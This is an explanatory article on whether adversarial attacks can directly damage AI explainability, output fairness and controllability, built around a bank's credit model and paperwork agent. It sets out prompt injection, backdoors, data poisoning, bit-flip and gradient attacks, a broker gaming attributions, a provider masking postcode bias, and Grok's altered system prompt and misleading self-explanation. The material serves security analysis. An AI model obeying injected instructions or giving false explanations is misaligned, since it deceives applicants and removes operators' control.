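# Can adversarial attacks directly compromise explainability, output fairness and controllability in AI?

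## What are explainability, output fairness and controllability, and why is their link to security disputed?

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, whether through the data it learns from, the inputs it receives or the stored model. Information security specialists usually describe the damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which they call the CIA triad. People who use AI systems or are affected by them also expect the systems to give understandable reasons for their output (explainability), to produce output without bias for or against particular people or groups (output fairness), and to remain under the direction of whoever is responsible for them (controllability).

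Researchers disagree about how an attacker can damage explainability, output fairness and controllability. Some hold that the attacker must first breach a security property, usually integrity, and that this breach causes the other losses. Others hold that an attacker can directly corrupt an explanation, or the fairness of the output, without altering the data or the model. The answer affects what a defender should check. If the damage always requires an integrity breach, an organisation that reliably detects tampering with its model and data has covered most of the risk. Otherwise, it could pass every tampering check and still give its customers false explanations.

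### A bank with a credit model and an agent

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from an outside firm. The model takes inputs such as an applicant's income, debts and time in their current job, and returns an estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The bank lends at 0.65 or above. With each decision, the system produces a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input's influence on the output. Say the average applicant gets 0.70 and one applicant gets 0.58, so the bank refuses the loan. This applicant's attribution gives −0.15 for debts, −0.05 for a short time in the job and +0.08 for income. The scores sum to −0.12, the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average, and a loan officer can tell the applicant that debt was the main obstacle.

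An agent handles the paperwork. It is a large language model (a model that learns from vast amounts of text and responds to text with text) with access to software tools, so it can act as well as write. It reads payslips and letters, asks applicants for missing documents, enters the figures into the credit model and passes the finished file to an officer. The outside firm is the credit model's provider. The bank is the operator, which means it runs the system and is responsible for its use.

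In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define the security properties for systems like these. Confidentiality means that the training data, users' inputs, and the model's outputs and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) stay private. The bank loses confidentiality when an outsider reads applicants' files or copies the credit model. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, training data or infrastructure, although some authors also use the term to cover correct or expected output. The bank loses integrity when someone edits old loan records before the provider trains on them. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The bank loses availability when a flood of requests takes the agent offline, even for a morning.

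Explainability requires the bank's attribution to be readable and to name the inputs that moved the score. If the applicant's postcode drove the refusal but the attribution named debts, the officer would have a clear but false explanation.

For output fairness, researchers often calculate a demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable output. If the bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. (A gap does not prove bias by itself, since the groups may differ in income or debt.)

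Controllability means that the people responsible for a system can direct it, intervene in what it does and stop it. Bank staff have it if they can tell the agent which files to process, hold one back and switch the agent off. They have lost at least some of it if the agent, while running normally, emails a customer's file to a stranger because a letter in the file contained an instruction to do so.

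### The kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to change a model's output. An applicant might change several figures on the form by amounts too small for an officer to question, but chosen so that the score crosses 0.65.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker who added fake loan records to the bank's history could make the credit model predict that applicants from a certain district never repay.

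A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a backdoored model might automatically approve anyone who enters a particular employer's name. Banerjee and Aarne cite work in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The Japan AI Safety Institute's catalogue *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) covers instructions that the attacker either types in directly or plants in the system's information sources, such as a payslip that the bank's agent will read.

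An attacker can also change a model's weights by altering the model file or disturbing the memory that holds it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes a memory attack called Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip to flip bits in neighbouring rows. A single flipped bit can significantly degrade or alter a neural network's performance.

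Poisoned records, planted backdoors and flipped bits all change something that the bank or its provider is supposed to protect, so they count as integrity breaches under almost any definition. Adversarial examples and prompt injections are harder to classify, because they arrive in the forms and payslips that the bank asks applicants to submit, and they leave the model's weights and code unchanged.

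### Outside security, inside integrity, or somewhere else

Security researchers disagree about whether explainability and bias belong to their field. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, published by the UK government, strictly defines AI security as the triad and considers only risks that involve a willing adversary. It excludes bias, explainability, safety and trustworthiness. This leaves a gap, because someone who deliberately makes the bank's credit model unfair is an adversary, yet the harm they cause is out of scope.

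Kiribuchi and colleagues also define AI security by the triad, but they count damage to explanations as a failure of integrity. Their list of eleven impacts of attacks includes "interpretability malfunction", the deliberate distortion or corruption of the mechanism that explains a model's decisions. They trace it to two kinds of attack. One requires the attacker to tamper with the model. The other uses crafted inputs and requires only a large number of queries, so they evidently do not think that an integrity failure has to involve tampering. AISI Japan kept the entry under integrity in its second edition in April 2026, when the list had fifteen impacts.

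Neither catalogue has an entry for fairness. Both cite an account of the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from its users in 2016, but they record the case as data poisoning that led to "model malfunction". The catalogues also include loss of control under the familiar security terms "safeguard bypass" and "system compromise", both of which are kinds of integrity failure. They therefore imply that attacks on explanations and control are integrity attacks. This classification is partly a choice about how to group attacks, and it does not establish that another property failed before explainability or control did.

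Other papers have tried to settle the dispute by revising the triad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defends it as "still the most meaningful notion" for both the safety and the security of AI, but counts incorrect and unreliable responses as failures of integrity. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds trust and autonomy as separate requirements, arguing that the triad does not suit systems that generate knowledge claims and influence human decisions. For generative systems, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides integrity into four types and adds three properties to the triad, including authenticity, which concerns whether people can identify an output as synthetic.

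### The AI Security Map

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) raised the question in its present form. It lists explainability, output fairness and controllability as separate entries and makes a claim about how attacks reach them. The researchers work at KDDI Research, part of the Japanese telecommunications group KDDI. According to KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025), the Map is part of a wider effort to organise a fast-growing literature for a public website. The website opened in March 2025, and the paper followed in August.

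The Map has two halves. The "information system aspect" contains nine properties that an AI system should have: the three security properties, plus explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. The "external influence aspect" contains twenty elements that concern people and society, including privacy, medical care and critical infrastructure. Kato and colleagues list harms, causes and countermeasures for every property and element, and draw links from one half to the other. For instance, biased output from the bank's model would connect to an entry on consumers who lose jobs or life opportunities.

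On the system side, they record thirteen harms under the triad and one for each of the other six properties. The entries for the properties at issue are condensed below.

| Property | Definition in the Map | Harm | Compromised element | Attack or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The AI can explain the basis and process of its output | People have difficulty understanding the AI's results | Integrity | "Attacks on explainability" |
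| Output fairness | The AI does not produce biased outputs towards specific individuals or groups | Bias in the output | Integrity | Bias in training data |
| Controllability | Administrators control the AI, and it does not run amok or affect other environments | Output or behaviour that administrators did not intend | Integrity | Adversarial examples; direct and indirect prompt injection; backdoor attacks; cyber attack |

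Integrity is the compromised element in every row. It is also the compromised element for safety, accuracy and trustworthiness, so the paper calls it the most influential property on the system side. This finding also shapes the paper's advice on defence.

The last column is much less uniform. The explainability entry, "Attacks on explainability", gives a target but no method. The output fairness entry is not an attack but bias in training data, which can arise unintentionally. The work Kato and colleagues cite there, by Shankar and colleagues in 2017, is about how poorly open data sets represent the developing world. Elsewhere in the Map they list poisoning as an attack on integrity with consequences for consumer fairness, but they don't include it in the output fairness row. Only controllability has a list of recognisable attacks. The cell is empty for safety and accuracy, as one would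 expect if harm to those properties came only through loss of integrity.

The paper's text also supports two readings. In describing the Map's structure, Kato and colleagues state that breaches of the triad affect the other system properties. When they discuss the table, they write that "some elements can be caused by specific attacks" (presumably meaning the harms to those elements), and that the harms can also result from a compromise of the triad. The word "also" implies that these are two separate routes. Some of their other wording allows for this too, since they say that the triad is compromised first "in many cases" and that they organised the other properties "mainly" by their being affected when it is. Read this way, the claim describes a tendency. The table cannot show the exceptions, though, because even an entry with its own specific attacks has integrity in the next column.

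Adversarial examples, prompt injection and backdoors cause a further difficulty because the Map lists each of them under both integrity and controllability. Under integrity they manipulate outputs or produce harmful responses, and under controllability they produce behaviour that administrators did not intend. Kato and colleagues put these effects in order. In their worked example, a prompt injection compromises a language model's integrity and then its controllability, and the attacker then uses the model to write disinformation that eventually influences people who have never used the system. Only the first two steps are hard to tell apart. When the bank's agent obeys a sentence in a payslip, its obedience is both the unexpected output and the loss of control, and it is hard to see what observation would show that integrity was compromised first.

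Their example for explainability has a different weakness. They argue that if an attack on integrity stops the system from returning the expected predictions, it may become impossible to explain the predictions. But feature attribution works as well on a wrong prediction as on a right one. Suppose poisoned records lead the credit model to refuse a reliable applicant because of the district where they live. The attribution could accurately show that the district was the reason, and the bank might discover the poisoning that way. Explainability fails only if something goes wrong with the attribution itself.

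The Map is a classification of literature, so it contains no measurements that could settle the dispute. Kato and colleagues assigned the harms and elements by hand, from papers and guidelines. They ran no experiment on any link between properties, and they acknowledge that the degree of each impact is unclear and that quantitative risk assessment remains to be done. In their one trial, they had GPT-4.1 read a news article about the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and pick out the relevant harms from the Map's list, which tested the Map as a reading aid. Seira Hidano, a co-author who leads the project, wrote in its annual report for fiscal 2024, *安心安全な AI 利活用の為の知識・技術の体系化と知識集約環境構築*, that user surveys and similar work would assess the validity of the website's contents, including the Map.

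Help Net Security's *AI Security Map*, a trade-press article that shares the paper's short title, keeps the paper's main point, advising security managers that a compromise of integrity puts many other elements at risk. It omits the paper's remark about specific attacks on some of the other properties. Kat Traxler of the security company Vectra AI, whom the article quotes, leaned towards a different view, warning that people can exploit biases and vulnerabilities even in AI systems that function properly.

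The finding about integrity is also somewhat circular. Kato and colleagues began with attacks on the triad and then added the properties that a compromise of the triad affects, so their procedure would tend to produce a table full of integrity entries. Their definition of integrity also makes such entries more likely, because it requires both that nobody has tampered with the models and algorithms and that the outputs are as expected. A bank whose AI agent follows instructions hidden in a stranger's payslip fails that definition even if nobody has altered any of its files.

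## When does an attack on one of these properties count as direct?

If integrity requires only that nobody has tampered with anything, the conclusion about that bank reverses. The attack is the same, but the agent following the payslip's instructions then counts purely as a loss of control.

Narrow integrity means that nobody has made an unauthorised change to the data, model, code or configuration. Broad integrity, which Kato and colleagues use, also requires the outputs to be as expected. A direct attack makes explainability, output fairness or controllability fail while the system still meets a stated definition of each security property. An indirect attack makes one of them fail by first breaching a security property. An attack can be direct under narrow integrity but not under broad integrity, so whether it counts as direct depends on which definition is used.

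### Where the two meanings come from

Information security used "integrity" in both senses before AI researchers adopted the word. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses an older distinction between data integrity and system integrity. Data integrity, which is close to narrow integrity, means that nobody has altered information without authorisation. For an AI system, that information includes training data, weights, code, software libraries and configuration files. System integrity, which is close to broad integrity, means that the system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation.

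Qi and colleagues treat adversarial examples and prompt injection as threats to system integrity. If a language model manages someone's apps, for instance, an attacker should not be able to manipulate it into deleting messages or transferring money. They also point out that a loss of data integrity can lead to a loss of system integrity, and vice versa. Poisoned training data can put a backdoor into a model, and if a system automatically runs code that its model writes, an attacker who manipulates the model's output can corrupt the system's files.

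An earlier definition of integrity puts the boundary in a third place. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security define integrity as a guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. An applicant who types a false salary into the bank's form hasn't tampered with anything, but the data are now incorrect, which violates integrity under this definition but not under the narrow one. In a footnote, they concede that AI researchers use "integrity" and "availability" somewhat differently from other security specialists, since many so-called attacks on availability work by corrupting a system's outputs on a large scale. Their example is a spam filter that an attacker has caused to block legitimate messages. The filter still runs, but it makes too many mistakes to be useful.

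A direct attack has to leave all three security properties intact, including availability, which Kato and colleagues define as the AI's ability to provide "the necessary features and services when needed". If the bank regards explanations as a necessary feature, an attack that leaves the explanation field blank breaches availability by this definition. An attack that delivers a false explanation on time does not obviously breach it.

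### How NIST, OWASP and ENISA set the scope

The most widely used American terminology comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks on predictive systems, such as the credit model, by the attacker's goal, which can be an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a privacy compromise. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce predictions that suit the attacker. It doesn't require unauthorised access, so an applicant can commit one by making calculated changes to their own form.

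The definition is broad in that respect, but it covers only predictions. If an attack changed the bank's attribution but left the estimate at 0.58, it would force no new prediction, so on a literal reading it would not violate integrity. Bias fits the definition more easily, because each loan refusal is based on a prediction. If the attacker wanted to have one group refused loans and the bank's objectives ruled that out, the attack would violate integrity. NIST's wording therefore leaves room for a direct attack on explainability, one that isn't an integrity violation, but very little room for such an attack on output fairness.

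For generative systems, such as the bank's agent, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category, "misuse violations", and list "misaligned outputs" under integrity. Prompt injection appears in all four categories, so you can't tell from the technique alone which property an attacker has breached. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. On that basis, a bias in the credit model is in scope if someone planted it, but not if the model absorbed it from old lending records.

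The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reaches a similar position on bias, but through its definition of security. The Exchange is an open project with more than 170 contributing authors, and its text contributes to international standards and to the standards for the EU's AI Act. The overview defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, and it counts manipulating a model's behaviour in unwanted ways as modification. Under this definition, an attacker can modify a model without changing its weights.

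The Exchange divides AI security into protecting confidentiality and protecting correctness. It counts availability under correctness because a missing result is not a correct one. Correctness has two parts, performance and impartiality, and impartiality means that the model does not discriminate between protected groups. Data and model engineers are responsible for "standard" correctness, when nobody is attacking the system, and security staff are responsible for correctness under attack. The Exchange accordingly mentions bias as a possible consequence of a compromised system. An attack that makes the credit model discriminate is an attack on correctness, so it cannot be a direct attack on fairness.

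It is less clear where explanations fit in this scheme. The OWASP AI Exchange lists explainability under responsible use, as information that helps people check whether a result is correct, and calls it a shared concern of security, privacy, safety and the business. It lists human oversight as a safeguard, along with limiting an AI system's access to what its task requires. If an explanation is a way to check correctness rather than part of it, a false explanation of a correct decision does not clearly fit anywhere in the scheme.

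Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) describe two scopes for AI cybersecurity in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The narrow scope covers protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components and their associated data and processes. The extended scope adds features such as explainability, oversight, accuracy, robustness and data quality. Fairness is not among their examples, although they expect data-quality procedures to look for bias. They adopt the narrow scope but discuss both, because the added features also help keep a system secure. Oversight, for instance, helps staff notice abnormal behaviour caused by a cyberattack.

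That example reverses the usual order, in which a loss of integrity comes first. An attacker who first disabled the bank's oversight of its agent could then tamper with other systems with less risk of discovery. Bezombes and colleagues also note that one European standards committee works on cybersecurity in the narrow sense, while another deals with AI and the extended features. They warn that the two fields may handle trustworthiness separately, for example when assessors check whether a product meets its requirements. If an attack corrupts explanations without tampering, each group could leave it to the other.

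Whether an attack is direct depends on how it reaches its target. The extended scope determines who is responsible for dealing with an attack, so including explainability in that scope does not make attacks on it direct.

### Longer lists and a single test

Some researchers have responded by adding to the three security properties. Qi and colleagues suggest two optional additions, auditability, which means that people can properly examine what a system does, and detectability, which means that they can recognise AI-generated content. Auditability comes closest to explainability, since an attacker can hide harmful functions inside a model that looks innocent. But they place explainability itself, and control over autonomous systems, under safety, which concerns the harm a system does to the world around it. Security, for them, protects the system from malicious outsiders. They treat fairness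 as a neighbouring discipline, but note that adversaries can easily introduce bias.

They make a weaker claim about the order of events than the Map does in its main finding. They say that a compromised security property can lead to harmful behaviour but need not, and that security is "oftentimes" a precondition for safety. This allows for some harms that occur without a prior breach.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* keeps the word "integrity" but splits it into model, output, provenance and semantic integrity. The split is useful because each kind can fail while the others hold. For example, a provider's cryptographic signature on a model file lets the bank confirm that nobody has changed the file since its release, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing a legal citation. The book classes an invented citation as a failure of output integrity and a normal fault, not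 an attack. Semantic integrity means that a model keeps behaving as its developers trained it to, across languages, phrasings and time. An agent that follows instructions in a payslip would probably violate it. The book covers fairness and explanation separately, in a chapter on ethics.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* merges the properties instead. It describes security as a game, in the sense that cryptographers use the word. The rules give an attacker certain powers, such as seeing the model, adding to its training data or adding to its prompts. The attacker wins by getting the system to produce a result that fails a test, written φ. The test can combine several requirements:

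φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here φ₁ requires the result to be helpful, φ₂ requires it to be harmless, which includes not discriminating, and ∧ means "and". If either requirement fails, φ fails and the attacker wins. If the system fails when no attacker has used any of these powers, the paper counts the failure as a safety problem.

### What a broad definition decides in advance

The bank could add a third requirement, φ₃, that every attribution must identify the inputs that actually affected the score. Any attacker who falsifies an attribution would then win the security game, so no experiment could find a false attribution while security is intact. The same applies to broad integrity if "expected outputs" include explanations, the approval rates of different groups and the agent's obedience to bank staff. These definitions make direct attacks on all three properties impossible without any evidence about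 models or attackers.

A definition of this kind prevents a security team from dismissing a biased model as somebody else's problem. The game also lets researchers split a system's security into smaller parts and prove that together they amount to the security of the whole, which is why the paper writes φ as a combination. But someone still has to decide what the expected output is. The paper accepts that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system, and Qi and colleagues note that definitions of fairness vary between cultures and can conflict. Before the bank can check broad integrity, it has to choose a measure of fairness, set a limit and measure the gap between groups, which amounts to checking fairness.

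If integrity is defined narrowly, the question is empirical, because researchers can try to corrupt an explanation without making any unauthorised change, and they may succeed or fail. But this definition makes some successes too easy. Adversarial examples and prompt injections usually leave narrow integrity intact, even when they ruin the system's predictions. Vassilev and colleagues, the OWASP AI Exchange and Qi and colleagues all count such attacks as security failures, and it would be unreasonable to call a credit model sound if altering a few digits can turn any refusal into an approval. The more informative cases are those in which nobody has tampered with the system and its predictions are still good.

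### Three questions to ask about an attack

Three questions pick out those cases, and the chapters that follow put them to each experiment:

1. What was the attacker optimising for?
2. Was anything accessed or changed without authorisation?
3. Did predictions or task performance stay within specification?

The attacker's aim distinguishes an attack on a property from an attack that merely disturbs it. If someone poisons the credit model to cause random errors, the approval rates of two groups may diverge by accident. This harms fairness, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker can make the model unfair on purpose. The distinction matters because deliberate attackers look for the worst case. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times.

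The question about authorisation tests narrow integrity. It covers access as well as change because some attacks need the model's weights, and an attacker who stole them has already breached confidentiality. Other attacks need only the answers that the system gives to any user. A breach that happens after the failure does not make the attack indirect. For example, when the bank's agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, the bank loses confidentiality only after it has lost control of the agent.

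It can also be unclear what access is authorised. The bank may allow anyone to request a quote, but its terms may forbid sending ten thousand requests to work out how the model behaves. An experiment that needs that many queries is weaker evidence of a direct attack than one that needs a handful, even if no technical barrier prevents the extra queries.

The question about specification covers the part of broad integrity that does not depend on the disputed property, so the specification has to leave that property out. For the credit model, the specification might be that the model correctly predicts repayment for at least 85 per cent of applicants. For the agent, it might be the share of files that it completes without error. If the credit model's specification already included a maximum gap of five percentage points between groups, any successful attack on fairness would violate it, and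 the answer would be known in advance. With fairness, an attacker cannot widen a gap in approval rates without changing decisions about some people, so one can ask only whether overall accuracy held up, whereas an attack on explanations could in principle leave every prediction unchanged.

An attack aimed at one of the three properties is direct in a strong sense if nobody gained unauthorised access or made an unauthorised change, and performance stayed within specification. If performance collapsed but there was still no unauthorised access or change, the attack is direct under a narrow definition of integrity, though under a broader one it is reasonable to say that integrity failed as well. If the attacker needed unauthorised access or changes, the attack is indirect, however precisely it changed the explanation or the approval rates.

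### One attack on the credit model

Suppose a loan broker submits applications on behalf of clients. The bank gives brokers an online tool that shows the estimate and the attribution for a draft application. The bank's officers check a client's documents by hand whenever a single input adds more than 0.10 to the estimate. One client has an estimate of 0.72, above the 0.65 that the bank requires. The attribution gives +0.14 for rental income, −0.08 for debts and −0.04 for time in the job. These sum to 0.02, the difference between the client's estimate and the average of 0.70. The rental income would trigger a check, which the broker would rather avoid.

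The broker therefore tries small, defensible variations in the draft, such as rounding the monthly rent, dating the job from the contract instead of the first day at work, or giving a card balance from just after a payment instead of just before. Eventually the tool shows +0.06 for rental income, −0.03 for debts and −0.01 for time in the job. The scores still sum to 0.02 and the estimate is still 0.72. Rental income still raises the estimate as much as before, but the attribution no longer shows this, and no officer looks at the documents. Only experiments can show whether this would work on a real model, but the classification does not depend on whether it would.

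The broker optimised for a misleading attribution, used only the access the bank had granted, and left the prediction unchanged. Whether the attack is direct in this case depends on how "direct" is defined.

| Definition | What integrity or security requires | Does the broker's attack breach it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow integrity | No unauthorised change | No | Direct |
| Berghoff and colleagues | Data complete, correct and free of tampering | No, as long as every figure is defensible | Direct |
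| Vassilev and colleagues (predictive systems) | Nobody forces the system to misperform and make the predictions they want | No, since the prediction is unchanged | Direct |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Outputs right for their business function, even under attack | Only if an attribution counts as an output | Unclear |
| Qi and colleagues (system integrity) | Intended function unimpaired | Yes, if the function includes telling officers which loans to check | Not direct |
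| Kato and colleagues | No tampering, and outputs as expected | Yes, if an attribution counts as an output | Not direct |
| *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, with φ₃ added | Result passes every part of φ | Yes | Not direct |

"Not direct" is more accurate than "indirect" in the last three rows, because an indirect attack breaches a security property first. In these rows nothing failed before the attribution did, so under these definitions the false attribution is itself the breach.

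Changing one detail at a time shows what each question adds. If a friend at the provider secretly edited the attribution code on the broker's behalf, the aim, the estimate and the false attribution would be the same, but the change to the code would be unauthorised. The attack would be indirect even under narrow integrity, and the bank could catch it by comparing the code with an approved copy. If the broker instead raised a refused client's estimate from 0.58 to 0.66, the attribution would change too, but it might still explain the new estimate accurately. The broker would have attacked the prediction, not the explanation. A false figure for the rent would breach integrity as Berghoff and colleagues define it, but not narrow integrity.

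### When the provider is the adversary

The credit model's provider could itself be misleading the bank. Researchers have shown that whoever builds a model can make it give harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Suppose that the model marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and that the provider has designed the attribution tool to name debts instead. The provider is authorised to design and change its own product, so narrow integrity holds. The bank's copy matches the one that the provider signed and released. (If the contract requires the bank to approve every update and the provider slips the change in later, the change is unauthorised and the attack is indirect after all.)

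Even broad integrity does not necessarily fail here, because that depends on whose expectations count. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* observes that, without regulatory oversight, the provider can decide what counts as true or ethical. If a provider trains its model to tell people that elephants can fly, a user who is told this is getting the output that the system's objectives call for. By the same reasoning, the postcode model and its attribution tool are working as intended. Broad integrity fails only if the relevant expectations are those of the bank or its applicants, and most definitions in the table do not specify whose expectations they mean.

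One could reasonably object that this is fraud, not an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe deliberate interference with a system, and Qi and colleagues describe protecting a system from malicious outsiders. A provider that sells exactly what it meant to sell has not interfered with anything. The bank can sue for breach of contract, and the provider may also have broken the law. Calling every dishonest product an adversarial attack would make the term too broad to be much use.

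But the provider's product is only part of the bank's system, which also includes the agent, the application portal and the officers who act on the attributions. To the bank, the provider is an outsider with a motive to deceive. Qi and colleagues already treat suppliers as possible adversaries when they discuss confidentiality, because a company that hosts an AI service can read its customers' logs. A security property can also fail without an intruder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts how Samsung lost confidentiality in April 2023 when its engineers pasted confidential source code into a public chatbot. An act can also be both fraud and an attack, as a phishing email is.

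The reply justifies keeping the provider in the discussion, but a provider's success in misleading the bank shows little about what anyone else could do. A provider controls the training data, the model and the attribution code, whereas a broker controls a few entries on a form. The provider's case does affect what the bank should check. The OWASP AI Exchange advises customers whose supplier will not explain how it handles a risk to accept the risk, add their own protections or go elsewhere. A bank that adds protections would have to test the attributions, because comparing its copy of the model with the provider's original would show only that the two match.

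## How does a security breach spread to explanations, fairness and control?

An outsider lacks the provider's authority over the bank's credit model, so the obvious way to corrupt the model's explanations or approval rates is to breach a security property first. This fits the indirect view. Kato and colleagues trace the loss of explainability, fairness and control to integrity breaches alone, but theft and overload can lead to the same losses, so the case for the indirect view is broader than the one in the Map.

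### Unauthorised changes to weights and data

*GPUHammer* (2025) applies Rowhammer, the bit-flipping attack, to the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large neural networks. The researchers attacked image classifiers that store each weight in a 16-bit format with an exponent. Flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. They made 50 attempts on each model over about 30 minutes, targeting a random weight each time, and kept the worst result. Two of the four bit flips they tested cut accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent, and to 0.02 per cent in the worst case.

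If this happened to the credit model, its estimates would be almost unrelated to the applicants. The attribution tool would still produce scores that add up, but they would describe how a broken model treats its inputs, so a refused applicant would get no usable reason. Approvals would be arbitrary, and one group might do worse than another by chance. The bank would probably notice a failure this large, but it might miss a targeted attack, which *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes as making a model wrong about specific inputs while it stays accurate on the rest.

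Checking the stored model file may reveal neither attack. According to *BitHydra* (2025), attackers can corrupt the copy of the weights in memory, so that the program loads the altered weights while the file on disk remains intact. The bank's file would still match the one the provider signed, even though integrity has failed in the narrow sense.

Small changes to training data can also do serious damage without much effect on overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), researchers relabelled 48 trucks as cars in the training data of a sound classifier, 0.5 per cent of the examples. The trained model then mistook trucks for cars 95.7 per cent of the time, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Trucks made up about 3 per cent of the data, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Likewise, if 3 per cent of the bank's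 applicants come from one district, the model could be wrong about all of them and its overall accuracy would fall by no more than three points.

*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tested the effect on fairness by corrupting the lung cancer labels of only one sex. As the share of corrupted labels for men rose towards 100 per cent, the difference in error rates between the sexes came close to 1, the largest possible value. Few attackers could corrupt that much of a hospital's data, but the experiment shows that an integrity breach can cause unfair output.

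For explanations, the clearest route runs through the attribution tool. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), write an explanation as

e(x) = φ(f, x; R)

where f is the model, x is the input and R is anything else the tool needs, such as a reference data set. The bank's tool compares each applicant with an average of 0.70, which comes from its reference set. Suppose an intruder replaces that set with one whose average is 0.50. The refused applicant's estimate is still 0.58, but the scores now sum to +0.08 instead of −0.12. The officer would see a refusal whose listed reasons, on balance, favour the applicant. This supports the indirect view better than the Map's own example for explainability. The prediction is untouched, an unauthorised change comes first, and the bank could find it by comparing the reference file with an approved copy.

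### The change to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a very public loss of control. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary received a discussion of those claims and an anti-apartheid song.

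In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved change, after which Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and President Trump.

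If xAI's account is right, a failure of narrow integrity caused a failure of control. The company could no longer direct what Grok talked about, although it could still intervene, and the replies stopped within a few hours. The replies were coherent throughout, so a fluency test would not have caught the problem.

The incident is much weaker evidence about fairness and explainability. Grok repeated a contested claim about a racial group, but nobody measured whether it treated users from different groups differently. Its behavior arguably remained explainable, because anyone who read the altered prompt could see why it had changed the subject. Grok's own explanations were less reliable. It told one user that a "rogue employee" had tampered with its prompt, which xAI's statement only implied, and there is no sign that the model had any record of who made the edit.

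The classification also depends on xAI's own account, and the company named nobody and gave few technical details. If the person had been authorised to change the prompt, the same instruction would have produced the same replies without a breach of integrity in the narrow sense. When Grok posted pro-Hitler remarks two months later, in July, xAI blamed a faulty update of its own. NDTV's *'We deeply apologise': Elon Musk's xAI after Grok's pro-Hitler remarks* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. The distinction matters in practice because a check for unauthorised changes could have caught the edit in May but not the update in July.

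### What a stolen model gives an attacker

An attacker who steals a model's weights can calculate gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each input would move some quantity L, such as the model's error. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate this from the model's answers. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, use a standard procedure that repeats one step:

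xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, α is the size of the step, and Π pulls the input back if the total change exceeds a set limit. At each step the attacker nudges every input in the direction that increases L. Chai and Wang set L to the model's error to attack accuracy, and to the gap between two groups' average scores to attack fairness. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Someone who stole the credit model to get one loan approved could therefore use the same copy to look for ways to make the model discriminate.

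Gradients also help an attacker choose which bits to flip. *GPUHammer*'s random attempts were enough to wreck a model, but precise damage takes more knowledge. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, most earlier methods search for the bit whose flip would increase the error most, which requires gradients at the true values of the weights. The paper's own method doesn't need those values, so stealing the model makes such attacks easier but is not essential. An attacker can also use a substitute model to design poisoned records, as *Adversarial Bias* (2025) does to make a classifier unfair. The paper leaves open how well this works when the substitute differs from the target, a problem that an attacker with a stolen copy would not have.

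The clearest measurement of how much gradients help an attacker comes from research on copying models. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attacker trained a copy of a small image classifier to 95 per cent accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. The case that gradients also help with the later steps, such as corrupting a model's explanations or widening a gap between groups, rests on how those attacks work rather than on a measured gain.

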